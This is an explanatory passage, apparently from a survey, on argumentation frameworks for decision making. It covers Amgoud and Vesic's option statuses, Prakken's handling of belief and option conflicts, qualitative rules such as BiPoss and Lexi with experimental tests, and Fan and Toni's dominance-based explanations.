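| Does the goal promote the value? | Does staying dry protect our health? | none |

For example, if wind reduces the certainty that an umbrella keeps its owner dry to 0.6, the strength of the pro for taking the umbrella falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

The last question has no counterpart because Amgoud and Prade take the goals and their priorities as given. Separating goals from values matters when several people have to agree. Two doctors may both want to discharge a patient early, one for the patient's comfort and the other to free a bed. If a bed becomes free elsewhere, only the second doctor loses a reason for the early discharge. If the doctors also rank the two values differently, Bench-Capon's value-based frameworks apply.

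The scheme does not itself measure an argument's strength, and someone has to think of the critical questions and answer them. Girle, Hitchcock and colleagues, in *Decision Support for Practical Reasoning*, describe when a fixed list of factors is enough. A doctor prescribing a drug for a known condition considers a few familiar things, such as efficacy, side effects, drug interactions and cost. A program can list each drug's pros and cons under these headings. A student deciding what to do after leaving school has no such list and may have to question their own goals, so critical questions are more useful for that decision.

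### Two earlier systems

Amgoud and Prade name two earlier attempts to formalise arguments for decisions. John Fox and Simon Parsons published theirs in 1997, with examples from medicine. They attach values to statements describing desirable or undesirable outcomes, and combine each value with the strength of the belief that the outcome will occur. A *dictionary* lists the result of each combination. For example, probable success in achieving a very valuable outcome might give good support for an action. Users can choose a dictionary to suit their scale, which may be as simple as plus and minus signs. Amgoud and Prade object that the combinations have only an empirical basis, and that the system does not explicitly separate knowledge from goals.

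*Arguing for Decisions* (Bonet and Geffner, 2013) describes the other system, which first appeared in 1996. Its rules connect an action and its circumstances with a goal. Positive goals are outcomes a person wants to achieve and give reasons for an action, while negative goals are outcomes to avoid and give reasons against it. If no other rule interferes, a reason is *strong* when the circumstances it needs are likely, *weak* when they are plausible, and *empty* when they are unlikely.

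In their example, someone wants to fetch a newspaper. Getting it is the most important goal, followed by not getting wet and then by not having to carry an umbrella. Rain is plausible. By the definitions, the reasons are:

| Action | Newspaper | Getting wet | Carrying an umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go with the umbrella | strong, for | empty | strong, against |
| Go without it | strong, for | weak, against | empty |
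| Do nothing | empty | empty | empty |

Bonet and Geffner call the reason based on carrying the umbrella weak. Their definition makes it strong, but the result is the same. The procedure takes the goals in order of importance and keeps only the best actions at each step. It first rules out doing nothing, which would not get the newspaper, and then going without the umbrella, which risks getting wet. If rain were unlikely, going with or without the umbrella would be equal on the second goal, and the procedure would choose going without it because carrying it is a burden.

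Visser, Hindriks and Jonker (2012) object that this model treats plausible and likely beliefs equally. This is often true across different goals, but not when two actions are compared on the same goal, where a strong reason outranks a weak one. In the newspaper example, plausible rain rules out going without the umbrella just as likely rain does, even though carrying the umbrella is certain to be a burden. Bonet and Geffner accept that putting important goals first in this way is not always reasonable, and intend the approach for simple everyday decisions.

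When information is missing, the conclusion in Bonet and Geffner's model depends on whether a goal is positive (something to achieve) or negative (something to avoid). The model assumes that a goal is not true unless a rule makes it true. If no rule applies to a student's exam, it assumes that she does not pass if passing is a positive goal, but that she does not fail if failing is a negative goal. Amgoud and Prade avoid this ambiguity by writing every goal as something to achieve, such as "not overloaded", but they then cannot distinguish avoiding a harm from gaining a benefit. Amgoud's later model has separate positive and negative goals.

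Amgoud and Prade criticise Bonet and Geffner for considering only one goal in each reason and for not distinguishing optimists from pessimists, but taking the goals one at a time has an advantage. Suppose that the umbrella is broken, so it still overloads its owner but doesn't keep off the rain. If the certainty of rain is 0.8, taking it and leaving it both have a pessimistic value of 0 and an optimistic value of 0.2, because the risk of getting wet determines all four values. Taking the umbrella is clearly worse, yet the options are equal on both criteria. Under Bonet and Geffner's procedure, the options tie on getting wet, so the next goal decides in favour of leaving the umbrella. To address this problem in their own approach, Amgoud and Prade suggest comparing lists of values instead of single numbers, so that an option's other weak points also count.

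### Certainty and priority on one scale

In the umbrella example, the optimist compares 0.7, which comes from the priority of not being overloaded, with 0.8, which comes from the certainty of rain. He leaves the umbrella at home exactly when the importance of not being overloaded exceeds the certainty of rain. Amgoud and Prade explicitly assume a common scale for the two.

The assumption is stronger than it looks, because the numbers otherwise express only an order. If the user gives "not overloaded" a priority of 0.1 instead of 0.3, it is still the less important of the two goals, and the certainty of rain is still 0.2. But the optimistic value of taking the umbrella is now 0.9, more than the 0.8 for leaving it, so the optimist takes it. The pessimist is unaffected here, since leaving the umbrella has the value 0 with either priority.

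A common scale also permits questionable trade-offs. In Amgoud's later model, an option argument's rating is the smaller of its certainty and the importance of the goal it achieves or violates. On her scale from 0 to 5, an argument with certainty 3 and importance 2 therefore ranks above one with certainty 1 and importance 5. Few doctors would accept this ranking if the first argument were that a drug will probably relieve a mild symptom and the second that it may cause a fatal reaction. Amgoud calls the rule open to discussion because it gives certainty and importance equal weight.

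Bonet and Geffner avoid comparing degrees of belief with degrees of importance. They need only a ranking of the goals and a judgement of whether each circumstance is likely, plausible or unlikely. The drawback is that no number of lesser goals can outweigh a more important one.

Users who want a common scale can calibrate it by asking themselves how certain they would have to be of rain before carrying an umbrella. For an optimist, the answer is the priority of not being overloaded. Someone who cannot answer such questions, or whose answers vary from one decision to the next, has no basis for comparing certainties with priorities.

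## Removing reasons that rest on refuted beliefs

The previous section assumed that the beliefs behind the pros and cons were consistent. In practice, people who face a choice often disagree about the facts as well. Vesic (2008), in *An abstract argumentation framework for decision making*, gives the example of a patient with colonic polyps deciding whether to have surgery. Surgery would save the patient's life if the polyps led to cancer, but it has side effects. The patient cares more about staying alive, so the reason for surgery is stronger. But this reason depends on the belief that there may be cancer. If a biopsy refutes that belief, the patient should drop the reason, however important staying alive is.

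### From two steps to one graph

In 2005, Amgoud put belief arguments and option arguments into a single graph. Some of the option arguments show that an option achieves or violates a goal, and the others derive an option directly from a rule, such as a guideline that recommends surgery for cancer. The grounded extension excludes option arguments that rest on refuted beliefs. A separate step then compares the options using the remaining arguments.

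In *A Unified and General Framework for Argumentation-based Negotiation* (2007), Amgoud, Dimopoulos and Moraitis made arguments for rival options attack each other, so that much of the comparison takes place within the graph. They also introduced four statuses for an option and ranked them. In *Making decisions through preference-based argumentation* (2008), they developed this into a general decision method. Amgoud and Vesic worked out how a new argument can change the ranking in *Revising option status in argument-based decision systems* (2010).

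### The joint framework

The 2010 version starts with a set of options, of which the user must choose exactly one, a set of belief arguments and a set of option arguments. Each option argument supports one option, and an option may have no arguments at all. There are three attack relations and three orderings by strength:

| Arguments | When they attack | Which is stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Two belief arguments | when their contents conflict | the one with more certain premises |
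| Two option arguments | when they support different options | depends on certainty and on the importance of the goals |
| A belief argument and an option argument | when the belief argument undermines a belief behind the option argument, never the reverse | always the belief argument |

Option arguments attack each other for a different reason than belief arguments do. It may be true both that surgery would save the patient's life and that going without surgery would avoid side effects. These arguments conflict only because the patient cannot do both. A stronger option argument can therefore defeat another even if there is nothing wrong with the weaker one.

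An attack succeeds, and is called a *defeat*, unless its target is at least as strong as its source. Attacks between equally strong arguments therefore fail in both directions. This makes sense for options, because equally good reasons for two options should leave them tied, but not for beliefs. If two equally reliable nurses disagree about whether a patient had a rash, neither report defeats the other, and the system accepts both. Belief arguments should keep the rule from Amgoud's 2005 model, under which an attack fails only if its target is strictly stronger than its source. The two reports then defeat each other, and the system does not accept both.

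In the surgery example, the argument for surgery defeats the argument against it because the patient's life matters more than the side effects. Suppose a biopsy then provides a belief argument that there is no cancer, and this argument is stronger than the one from the polyps that there may be cancer. The biopsy argument defeats both the polyp argument and the argument for surgery. The argument against surgery no longer has an accepted attacker, so it is in the grounded extension and the patient does not have surgery.

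### Why wishes cannot attack evidence

If option arguments could attack belief arguments, the patient's wish to avoid side effects would count as evidence against cancer. Researchers call this *wishful thinking*. In the 2005 model, an option argument may attack a belief argument, but the attack fails because belief arguments are always stronger. The later versions do not allow such attacks.

No option argument attacks a belief argument, so the belief arguments can be evaluated on their own. Amgoud and Vesic prove that adding an option argument never changes the status of a belief argument under grounded or preferred semantics.

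In *Combining sceptical epistemic reasoning with credulous practical reasoning*, Prakken discusses an apparent counterexample from Bench-Capon. John tends to achieve his goals, and one of them is to finish a paper, so he will probably finish it. This seems to derive a fact from a goal, but Prakken replies that the premise is an observer's belief that John has this goal, rather than the goal itself, and one belief may support another.

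A drawback of treating belief arguments as always stronger is that even a doubtful one can defeat an option argument. For example, a rumour that a laboratory makes mistakes defeats an option argument based on that laboratory's test. The option argument can then be accepted only if another belief argument, such as one based on the laboratory's good record, defeats the rumour. In the 2005 model, the graph always includes the belief arguments inside an option argument. In the later versions, arguments have no internal structure, so the user has to remember to add those belief arguments.

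### The status of an option

After evaluating the graph, the system sorts the arguments into three groups: skeptically accepted, credulously accepted and rejected. Rejected arguments belong to no extension. Credulously accepted arguments belong to some extensions but not all, which is a narrower definition than the usual one. Amgoud and Vesic use it to separate options supported in every extension from those supported only in some.

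The options then fall into four groups, from best to worst:

1. *Acceptable*: at least one argument for the option is skeptically accepted.
2. *Negotiable*: no argument for it is skeptically accepted, but at least one is credulously accepted.
3. *Non-supported*: there are no arguments for it.
4. *Rejected*: there are arguments for it, but all of them are rejected.

In the 2007 version, an option was negotiable only if all its arguments were undecided. An option with one undecided argument and one rejected argument therefore counted as non-supported, although it had some support. The later definition corrects this.

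### A worked example

Amgoud and Vesic illustrate the method with an abstract example, which we can turn into a choice between two flats. Two arguments support flat 1, that it has a balcony (a₁) and that it is close to work (a₂). One argument supports flat 2, that it is quiet (a₃). A belief argument, that there is a building site next door to flat 2 (b₁), attacks a₃. The tenant cares most about being close to work, then about quiet, then about a balcony, so a₂ is stronger than a₃, and a₃ is stronger than a₁.

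The argument a₃ attacks a₁ and a₂, and both attack it in return. The attacks from a₁ on a₃ and from a₃ on a₂ fail because their targets are stronger. This leaves three defeats:

a₃→a₁, a₂→a₃, b₁→a₃

Nothing defeats a₂ or b₁, so the first round of the grounded calculation accepts them. They defeat a₃, the only argument that defeats a₁, so the second round adds a₁. The grounded extension is {a₁, a₂, b₁}, which is also the only preferred extension. Flat 1 is acceptable and flat 2 is rejected.

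The tenant now learns that flat 2 is close to her mother's home. This gives a new argument for flat 2, e, but she cannot say how it compares with the other arguments. Neither argument in an incomparable pair is at least as strong as the other, so e and a₁ defeat each other, as do e and a₂. Arguments e and a₃ do not attack each other because they support the same flat. The building site does not affect e.

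Under grounded semantics, b₁ is now the only argument that nothing defeats. It defeats a₃, but a₁, a₂ and e each still have a defeater that b₁ does not defeat, so the calculation stops at {b₁}. All four option arguments and both flats are rejected.

Under preferred semantics, every extension contains b₁ and excludes a₃. The argument e defeats a₁ and a₂, and both of them defeat e, so no extension contains e together with either one. Both {b₁, a₁, a₂} and {b₁, e} defend themselves against these defeats, so they are the preferred extensions. Each of a₁, a₂ and e belongs to only one of them, so both flats are negotiable.

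The result depends heavily on the tenant's answer when someone asks her to compare e with a₂:

| Strength of e | Grounded semantics | Preferred semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than a₂ | flat 1 acceptable, flat 2 rejected | same |
| Equal to a₂ | both acceptable | same |
| Stronger than a₂ | flat 2 acceptable, flat 1 rejected | same |
| Not comparable with a₁ or a₂ | both rejected | both negotiable |

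Someone who says "I can't say which matters more" could mean that the two reasons are equal or that they are not comparable. Under grounded semantics, both flats are acceptable on the first reading and both are rejected on the second. Anyone who builds such a system should therefore ask the user which she means.

### Predicting the effect of a new argument

Amgoud and Vesic also show how to predict these changes without recalculating the extensions. A new argument for an option can improve the status only of arguments for that option and worsen the status only of arguments for other options. Under grounded semantics, a rejected option becomes acceptable exactly when the new argument supports it and is accepted. The new argument is accepted if every argument that defeats it is defeated by a member of the old grounded extension that is either a belief argument or an argument for the same option.

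An acceptable option can also become rejected. Call an argument *protected* if accepted belief arguments defeat everything that defeats it, which includes arguments that nothing defeats. Under grounded semantics, a new argument turns an acceptable option into a rejected one exactly when:

- it supports a different option
- no accepted belief argument defeats it
- it defeats every protected argument for the acceptable option.

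In the example, both arguments for flat 1 are protected, a₁ because b₁ defeats its only defeater and a₂ because it has no defeaters. The new argument defeats both, so flat 1 is now rejected. If the tenant had cared more about living near work than living near her mother, a₂ would have survived, which would have been enough to keep flat 1 acceptable.

These conditions can help negotiators by showing which arguments could change the status of an offer and which are useless (Vesic, 2011, *Preference-based argumentation frameworks*). For example, a letting agent who wants to promote flat 2 would waste time making another argument that the building site refutes. To use the conditions this way, negotiators need some knowledge of the other side's arguments and preferences, which they may not have.

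### Failed reasons and missing reasons

The ranking puts an option whose arguments were all rejected below an option that never had any arguments. This is hard to defend in general. Suppose the tenant knows nothing about a third flat. It is non-supported, so at first it ranks between flat 1 and flat 2. She then learns that flat 2 is close to her mother's home. Because she cannot compare her good reasons for flats 1 and 2, grounded semantics rejects both flats, and the unknown flat comes first.

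"Rejected" covers three situations that should have different effects:

- The option's reasons rest on false beliefs. If the refutation shows only that a source was unreliable, the option has as much evidence in its favour as one with no arguments, so the two should rank equally. If it shows that the option has a defect, such as noise from a building site, there is a good case for ranking it lower.
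- The option's reasons are sound, but a rival has stronger ones. Vesic mentions a choice between coffee, orange juice and no drink. Suppose that there is a strong reason for coffee, a weaker one for juice and none for having no drink. Coffee is acceptable and juice is rejected, so having no drink ranks second. If the café has run out of coffee, the ranking recommends going without, although there is a perfectly good reason to have juice. Removing coffee from the options and recalculating gives the right answer, so the ranking is unreliable as a list of second choices.
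- The option's reasons are undecided, as in the example of the flats. Such an option should rank above one with no reasons at all.

The ranking also lets a bad argument harm the option it supports. If someone says that the third flat is quiet and an accepted belief argument refutes this, the flat drops from non-supported to rejected. Amgoud and Vesic state that an argument defeated in this way does not affect the system's output. Their proof covers the status of the other arguments, but an option that had no arguments before can still change status. In a negotiation, one side could exploit this by giving an obviously false reason for an option it wants ranked lower.

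### Leaving out the cons

The 2005 model includes arguments against options, but the 2007 model omits them for simplicity. The 2010 version justifies the omission by its link with the pessimistic criterion, which needs only arguments for an option (pros). Drawbacks still count, because a pro is weaker if it leaves an important goal unmet, and a drawback of one option can also appear as a pro for another. In the surgery example, the side effects appear only as a reason not to have surgery.

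This works well with two options, but not always with more. Suppose drug A is the best treatment, drug B has a small but real benefit, and drug C is toxic and has no known benefit. The argument for A defeats the argument for B, so B is rejected. C has no pros, so it is classed as non-supported and ranks above B. In the 2005 paper, Amgoud wrote that an option should be discarded if the only acceptable arguments about it are against it. That rule would remove C, but the later models cannot apply it because they contain no cons.

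The explanation is also worse. A doctor who asks why a drug ranks low can see that its pros were outweighed by stronger ones, but the system has no argument against the drug based on its toxicity.

### The effect of the semantics

*On revising offer status in argument-based negotiations* (Amgoud and Vesic, 2009) compares the results of different semantics. Every option acceptable under grounded semantics is also acceptable under preferred semantics, and every option rejected under preferred semantics is also rejected under grounded semantics. No option can be negotiable under grounded semantics, because grounded semantics has only one extension.

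Changing the semantics can move an option from the bottom of the ranking to the top. Vesic gives an example with the same pattern of attacks as the one that separated skeptical acceptance from the grounded extension in the first section. Suppose the only option is to take a train, and a report of a strike defeats the argument for it. Two newer reports both imply that there is no strike, but they contradict each other. According to one, the union called the strike off, and according to the other, the union never planned it. Both preferred extensions exclude the report of a strike and contain the argument for the train, so the train is acceptable under preferred semantics. The grounded extension is empty, so the train is rejected under grounded semantics.

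Amgoud and Vesic consider preferred semantics the most suitable because preferred extensions always exist and make more options acceptable than grounded semantics does. But accepting more options is not an advantage in itself, and a better reason to avoid grounded semantics is that it gives undecided and defeated arguments the same status.

Their results suggest using all the complete extensions as a compromise. This makes the same options acceptable as grounded semantics does and rejects the same options as preferred semantics does. For the flats, the complete extensions after the new argument are {b₁}, {b₁, a₁, a₂} and {b₁, e}, so both flats are negotiable and rank above the unknown one. In the train example, the train is negotiable instead of acceptable or rejected.

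Preferred semantics can also underrate an option that is supported by different reasons in different extensions. Suppose one forecast predicts rain and another strong sun, and the tenant cannot tell which is better. An umbrella would be useful either way, but the argument about rain belongs to one extension and the argument about sun to the other. Because neither argument belongs to both, taking the umbrella is only negotiable. The same problem arose with Ana in the hospital database, who was a member of staff in every repair but for a different reason in each. The 2005 model avoids this problem for beliefs by requiring only that every extension support the same conclusion. Applying that rule to options would make taking the umbrella acceptable.

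*Extending argumentation to make good decisions* (2009) proposes yet another semantics, based on "super-stable" extensions, to take better account of preferences.

### Filtering first or evaluating everything together

The alternative to a single evaluation is to settle the beliefs, remove the option arguments that depend on refuted ones, and then compare the options. *Using arguments for making and explaining decisions* (2009) follows a two-step approach of this kind. *Making decisions through preference-based argumentation* makes three objections to it:

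- The accepted arguments in an argumentation system are supposed to support the good options.
- It is difficult to test whether one option is the best without calculating the whole ranking.
- It is difficult to analyse how a new argument changes the ranking.

The first objection is weak because a poor option can have a sound argument in its favour. A two-step method keeps that argument and lets a better one outweigh it. For the flats, this method would remove only the claim that flat 2 is quiet. The tenant would then see that flat 1 has a balcony and is close to work, and that flat 2 is close to her mother. These reasons describe her choice better than two rejections.

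The other two objections are more practical, but a result in Amgoud and Vesic weakens them. It concerns systems without belief arguments in which all option arguments attack each other, even those for the same option. Under preferred semantics, an argument in such a system is skeptically accepted exactly when it is at least as strong as every other argument. The graph therefore only identifies the strongest arguments, which comparing them directly can do just as well. Direct comparison can also test a single option or take in a new argument.

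Making arguments for the same option attack each other is also unwise, because an extra reason for an option can then lower its status. If coffee has the strongest argument, and someone adds a second argument for coffee that is not comparable with the first, neither argument belongs to every extension, and coffee drops from acceptable to negotiable.

Prakken gives a stronger reason for separating the two kinds of reasoning: people should treat unresolved conflicts about beliefs differently from unresolved conflicts about options. John, a lecturer, has promised to give a talk in a distant town on Friday, but also wants to finish a paper. He could work on the train, but not in a car or on a bus. One friend warns him of a rail strike and another doubts that there will be one. He has no reason to trust either friend more, so he should not rely on the train. If the car and the bus are equally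 good, however, he should just pick one. Baroni and Giacomin (2018) explain in *Some Considerations on Epistemic and Practical Reasoning in Abstract Argumentation* that conflicts about beliefs come mainly from uncertain or incomplete information, while conflicts about options arise because a person cannot achieve every goal.

Prakken's method first calculates the grounded extension of the whole graph. It then removes every argument that has an unanswered objection from a belief argument, meaning one that no member of the grounded extension defeats. Finally, it calculates the preferred extensions of what remains. In the example, the two beliefs about the strike defeat each other, the belief in a strike defeats the argument for the train, and the argument for the train defeats those for the car and the bus, which defeat each other. The results are:

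| Method | Train | Car | Bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One graph, grounded semantics | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| One graph, preferred semantics | negotiable | negotiable | negotiable |
| Prakken's method | removed | possible choice | possible choice |

Only Prakken's method produces useful advice for John. Grounded semantics rejects the car and the bus because the train might be better. Preferred semantics ranks all three equally, even though the train may not run.

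Prakken nevertheless rejects settling all beliefs before considering any options. Whether the train will run matters to John only if he intends to give the talk, so his goals determine which beliefs are worth investigating. This is a good reason to investigate beliefs only as they become relevant, but it does not change which beliefs he should accept. Prakken also provides a dialogue procedure that tests one argument at a time and examines beliefs only when they bear on that argument.

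The doctor in the first section faces a similar choice if two equally credible records disagree about whether the patient is allergic to penicillin. Suppose the argument for penicillin is that it works quickly and is safe for this patient. The argument for another drug is that it works more slowly but cannot cause a penicillin reaction. Prakken's method removes the argument for penicillin because it depends on the disputed record, and leaves the argument for the other drug.

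The result changes if the doctor words the reasons differently. If the argument for penicillin is only that it clears the infection, and the argument for the other drug is that the patient is allergic, then only the second argument depends on the disputed allergy. The method removes that argument and leaves penicillin as the only choice for a patient who may well be allergic. The doctor can avoid this by basing the argument for the safer drug on what that drug guarantees, which holds whether or not the patient is allergic.

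## Ranking the options and explaining the choice

After the user removes the reasons that rest on refuted beliefs, the last step is to compare the remaining pros and cons of each option. In *Benjamin Franklin's 1772 letter to Joseph Priestley*, Franklin explains that people find this hard because they do not have all the reasons in mind at once, so their inclination changes with the reasons they are thinking of. He divides half a sheet of paper into two columns, writes down the pros and cons over several days, and then estimates their weights. If a pro and a con seem equal, he strikes out both. If one pro seems equal to two cons, he strikes out all three. He continues until he sees which side has reasons left.

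Franklin's method needs no numbers, but it needs judgements such as "this reason is worth those two". Many *decision principles*, which are rules that rank options by comparing the arguments for and against them, avoid such judgements.

### Three classes of decision principle

In *Using arguments for making and explaining decisions*, an option has a pro if it is certain to achieve a goal or to avoid a *rejection* (an outcome the person doesn't want). It has a con if it is certain to miss a goal or to lead to a rejection. The paper divides decision principles into three classes. To give an example of each, let every pro and con have a level of importance, with higher numbers for more important ones. For an option A, let A⁺ be the level of its most important pro and A⁻ the level of its most important con, using 0 where it has none.

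- *Unipolar* principles use only the pros or only the cons. For example, A is at least as good as B if A⁻ ≤ B⁻.
- *Bipolar* principles use both. For example, A is at least as good as B if A⁺ ≥ B⁺ and A⁻ ≤ B⁻.
- *Non-polar* principles first merge all the arguments about an option into one. For example, we can add up the weights of A's pros, subtract the weights of its cons, and do the same for B. A is at least as good as B if its total is at least as high.

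If doing nothing has no cons, the unipolar example favours it whatever the other options offer. A gradual semantics can serve as a non-polar principle if each option is a node in the graph, with its pros as supporters and its cons as attackers.

### Comparing the most important reasons

Dubois, Fargier and Bonnefon (2008), in *On the Qualitative Comparison of Decisions Having Positive and Negative Features*, study people who can rank their reasons but not measure them. They assume that pros and cons share one scale of importance and that each level is far more important than the one below, so a group of reasons is only as important as its most important member.

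They call this bipolar rule the Pareto rule and show that it often gives no answer. In one example, Lucy is short of money and plans to spend the summer at home. Her brother then invites her to his magnificent estate on the Riviera, where the only drawback is her mildly annoying sister-in-law. The estate is a level-2 pro, the sister-in-law is a level-1 con, and staying at home has no pros or cons. The invitation has both the more important pro and the more important con, so the Pareto rule cannot compare the two options, although most people would go.

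Their basic rule, *BiPoss*, counts a con of one option as a pro of the other. A is at least as good as B if

max(A⁺, B⁻) ≥ max(B⁺, A⁻).

For Lucy, the left side is 2 for the Riviera and the right side is 1, so she goes.

Dubois and colleagues prove that BiPoss is the only rule that satisfies a particular set of axioms. Most of these are mild. For example, the rule must be able to compare any two options, strict preferences must be transitive, and an extra pro must never harm an option. Two axioms are more demanding:

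- If A is better than B, and C is better than D, then the reasons of A and C together are better than the reasons of B and D together.
- The same holds with "at least as good as" in place of "better than".

The first of these prevents lesser reasons from adding up to a greater one. To see how it leads to BiPoss, suppose that A has a pro x that is more important than every con of A and every pro of B. Then:

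1. x alone is better than any single pro of B.
2. x together with any single con of A is better than nothing.
3. Any other pro of A is better than nothing, and nothing is better than any con of B.

If we combine all these comparisons, the better side contains all of A's reasons and the worse side contains all of B's, so A is better than B, as BiPoss requires. The reasoning is similar if the most important reason is a con of B.

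The second axiom produces many ties. An option with both a pro and a con at the top level ties with every other option, however good or bad, so two options can tie under BiPoss without being equally attractive. Dubois and colleagues consider this the most debatable part of the rule.

Ties also arise when two options share an important reason. Luka is choosing between two gyms that are both very expensive (a level-3 con). One is also badly located (a level-2 con) but has a squash court he might use (a level-1 pro). Under BiPoss the gyms tie because of the price, and the location makes no difference. The Pareto rule favours the badly located gym, because the two gyms' most important cons are equally important and only this gym has a pro.

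### Counting reasons level by level

Three refinements of BiPoss keep all its strict preferences but break some of its ties:

- *Discri* strikes out the reasons that both options share and applies BiPoss to the rest. For Luka, this removes the price and leaves the bad location as the most important reason, so he chooses the other gym.
- *BiLexi* also lets different reasons of the same level cancel. It goes down the levels until the options differ in their number of pros or their number of cons. A is at least as good as B if, at that level, it has at least as many pros and no more cons.
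- *Lexi*, the lexicographic rule, also lets an option's own pros and cons cancel. At each level it subtracts the number of cons from the number of pros. The option with the higher result at the highest level where the results differ is better.

BiLexi and Lexi differ when an option has both more pros and more cons. For example, Luc is choosing between two holidays. The first has gorgeous scenery, but it is very expensive and the airline has a terrible reputation. The second is in an undemocratic region but has a tennis court, a pool and a disco. These three amenities are at level 1, and all the other reasons are at level 2. At level 2, the first holiday has one more pro and one more con than the second, so BiLexi cannot compare them. Lexi subtracts cons from pros, which gives 1 − 2 = −1 for the first holiday and 0 − 1 = −1 for the second. Because they tie, Lexi compares them at level 1, where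 the second has three pros and the first has none, so Luc chooses the second.

| Rule | Lucy | Luka | Luc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | not comparable | badly located gym | first holiday |
| BiPoss | Riviera | tie | tie |
| Discri | Riviera | other gym | tie |
| BiLexi | Riviera | other gym | not comparable |
| Lexi | Riviera | other gym | second holiday |

According to a second theorem, Lexi is the only refinement of BiPoss that can compare any two options, is transitive, keeps the ranking of individual reasons, and satisfies *preferential independence*. Preferential independence means that adding the same new reason to both options never changes which is better.

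Lexi gains these properties by giving up the first demanding axiom. Suppose four pros are equally important. Lexi ranks the first two together above the third alone and above the fourth alone, but only level with the third and fourth together. Lexi is therefore unsuitable for someone who believes that reasons at the same level never add up.

If every reason has a different level, Discri, BiLexi and Lexi all reduce to a method that psychologists call *Take the Best*. A person goes through the reasons in order of importance and stops at the first one that favours one option over the other.

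### A case where the rules disagree

Suppose someone has two job offers. Job A pays very well (a level-3 pro) but has a long commute and short holidays (both level-2 cons). Job B has flexible hours (a level-2 pro) and no cons.

| Principle | Job A | Job B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important con only | 2 | 0 | B |
| Pareto rule | pro 3, con 2 | pro 2, con 0 | not comparable |
| BiPoss | max(3, 0) = 3 | max(2, 2) = 2 | A |
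| Lexi, at level 3 | 1 | 0 | A |
| Levels added as weights | 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 | 2 | B |

The sum in the last row treats the levels as amounts, although they give only an order. If a level-3 reason has weight u and a level-2 reason has weight v, then A scores u − 2v and B scores v, so A ranks higher exactly when u is more than three times v. With weights of 3 and 2, u is only one and a half times v, so B ranks higher. Weights of 30 and 2 would preserve the order of the levels but favour A.

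Lexi is equivalent to a sum with steeply rising weights. Dubois and colleagues show that if there are n possible reasons, a reason at level i can have weight nⁱ. With the four reasons here, the weights are 4³ = 64 at level 3 and 4² = 16 at level 2, so A scores 64 − 32 = 32 and B scores 16.

The rules therefore differ on how much inconvenience the high pay is worth, which is the kind of question Franklin asks. If the person thinks the pay is worth exactly as much as the two drawbacks, Franklin's method strikes out all three. A then has nothing left, and B still has its flexible hours. Franklin's method is more suitable for someone who can make this judgement, and Lexi for someone who can say only that the pay matters far more than any of the other reasons.

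### Which rule people follow

In *Comparing sets of positive and negative arguments*, Bonnefon and Fargier tested seven rules on 62 adults with an average age of 24. Each participant made 33 choices about joining clubs for collectors of stamps from an invented country. Joining a club meant receiving some stamps as a gift and giving up others as a fee. Four of the stamps were rare and four were common, and participants did not know what any would sell for. They could choose either option, say they were indifferent and would accept a random choice, or say they could not decide and would not accept a random choice.

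The table shows the average share of answers that five of the rules predicted correctly. The last column includes only the choices for which the rule predicts a strict preference.

| Rule | All choices | Strict predictions only |
|---|---|---|
| BiPoss | 13% | 83% |
| Pareto | 31% | 53% |
| Discri | 32% | 83% |
| BiLexi | 64% | 82% |
| Lexi | 77% | 79% |

BiPoss does badly overall because it predicts a strict preference in only four of the 33 choices, though most participants agreed with it in those four. Lexi predicts a strict preference in 32 of the 33, and it was the best of the seven rules for every participant. *Qualitative Heuristics for Balancing the Pros and Cons* (Bonnefon, Dubois and colleagues, 2008) compares eight rules on data from 62 participants and 33 choices, and Lexi again comes first.

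These results show that people count reasons and let them cancel, but not that people avoid numerical weights. In these 33 choices, the options never differ by more than four common stamps after gains and losses cancel. Someone who values a rare stamp at five common ones and adds up the values would therefore give the same answers as Lexi. Most participants valued rare stamps this highly, since 79% joined when a club offered one rare stamp in exchange for four common ones. An experiment would need to offer many more common stamps to distinguish Lexi from a weighted sum.

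The evidence that people cancel pros against cons within an option is also weaker than Bonnefon and Fargier suggest. They state that Lexi always predicted the most common answer in the choices that test this, but their table shows an exception. Participants chose between giving up a common stamp and giving up one rare stamp to gain another. Lexi predicts the exchange of rare stamps, but 45% preferred to give up the common stamp and only 38% preferred the exchange. Bonnefon and Fargier estimate that about 30% of participants gave cons more weight than pros, which would explain this result. Lexi can represent these people only if they put losses on a higher level than equivalent gains.

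One of the choices had the same structure as Luc's. In that case, 45% chose the option that corresponds to the second holiday, as Lexi predicts, but another 45% said they could not decide, as BiLexi predicts. A system that advises people could therefore use both rules. If two options are incomparable under BiLexi, the system can present the result from Lexi as a suggestion and point out the conflict.

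### Choosing by the goals an option meets

Fan and Toni (2022), in *Explainable Decision Making with Lean and Argumentative Explanations*, use less information. They record only which goals each option meets, and define three criteria:

- A *strongly dominant* option meets every goal.
- A *dominant* option meets every goal that any option meets.
- A *weakly dominant* option is one for which no other option meets all the same goals and at least one more.

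In their opening example, a financial adviser compares shares, bonds, unit trusts and real estate for a client who wants stability and low risk. Bonds meet both goals, so they are strongly dominant. If the client adds a third goal, rapid growth, and none of the investments offers it, bonds are no longer strongly dominant but are still dominant. If shares instead offer growth but not stability or low risk, bonds and shares are both only weakly dominant, because each meets a goal that the other does not.

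The criteria correspond to standard methods of multi-criteria decision making. Strong dominance is the *conjunctive method*, which accepts only options that pass every test. In a textbook example that Fan and Toni use, a graduate school sets minimum scores for English, a general test and average grades, and rejects the applicant with the best general test result because his grades are too low. Weak dominance is *Pareto optimality*, the usual requirement that no alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in one. Unlike the Pareto rule above, it compares all the goals rather than only the most important pro and con.

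If no option is dominant, at least two weakly dominant options meet different goals, so the client has to say which goals matter more. Fan and Toni let the client rank sets of goals. A weakly dominant option A is *g-preferred* if, whenever another weakly dominant option B meets a ranked set of goals that A does not, A meets a set ranked at least as high that B does not. For instance, the client may value growth more than stability or low risk alone, but less than both together. Bonds are then g-preferred. The usual lexicographic method would choose shares, because it considers the goals one at a time, starting with growth.

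Ranking sets of goals can therefore express a simple trade-off. But the number of sets doubles with every new goal, so the client can probably rank only a few of them. If the client cannot compare the sets that distinguish two options, there may be no g-preferred option.

### Explaining a choice with a dispute tree

Fan and Toni describe two kinds of explanation. A *lean* explanation gives only the goals and, where necessary, the competing options. For example, a lean explanation for choosing bonds is that they provide stability and low risk. An *argumentative* explanation also shows how the criterion leads to the choice.

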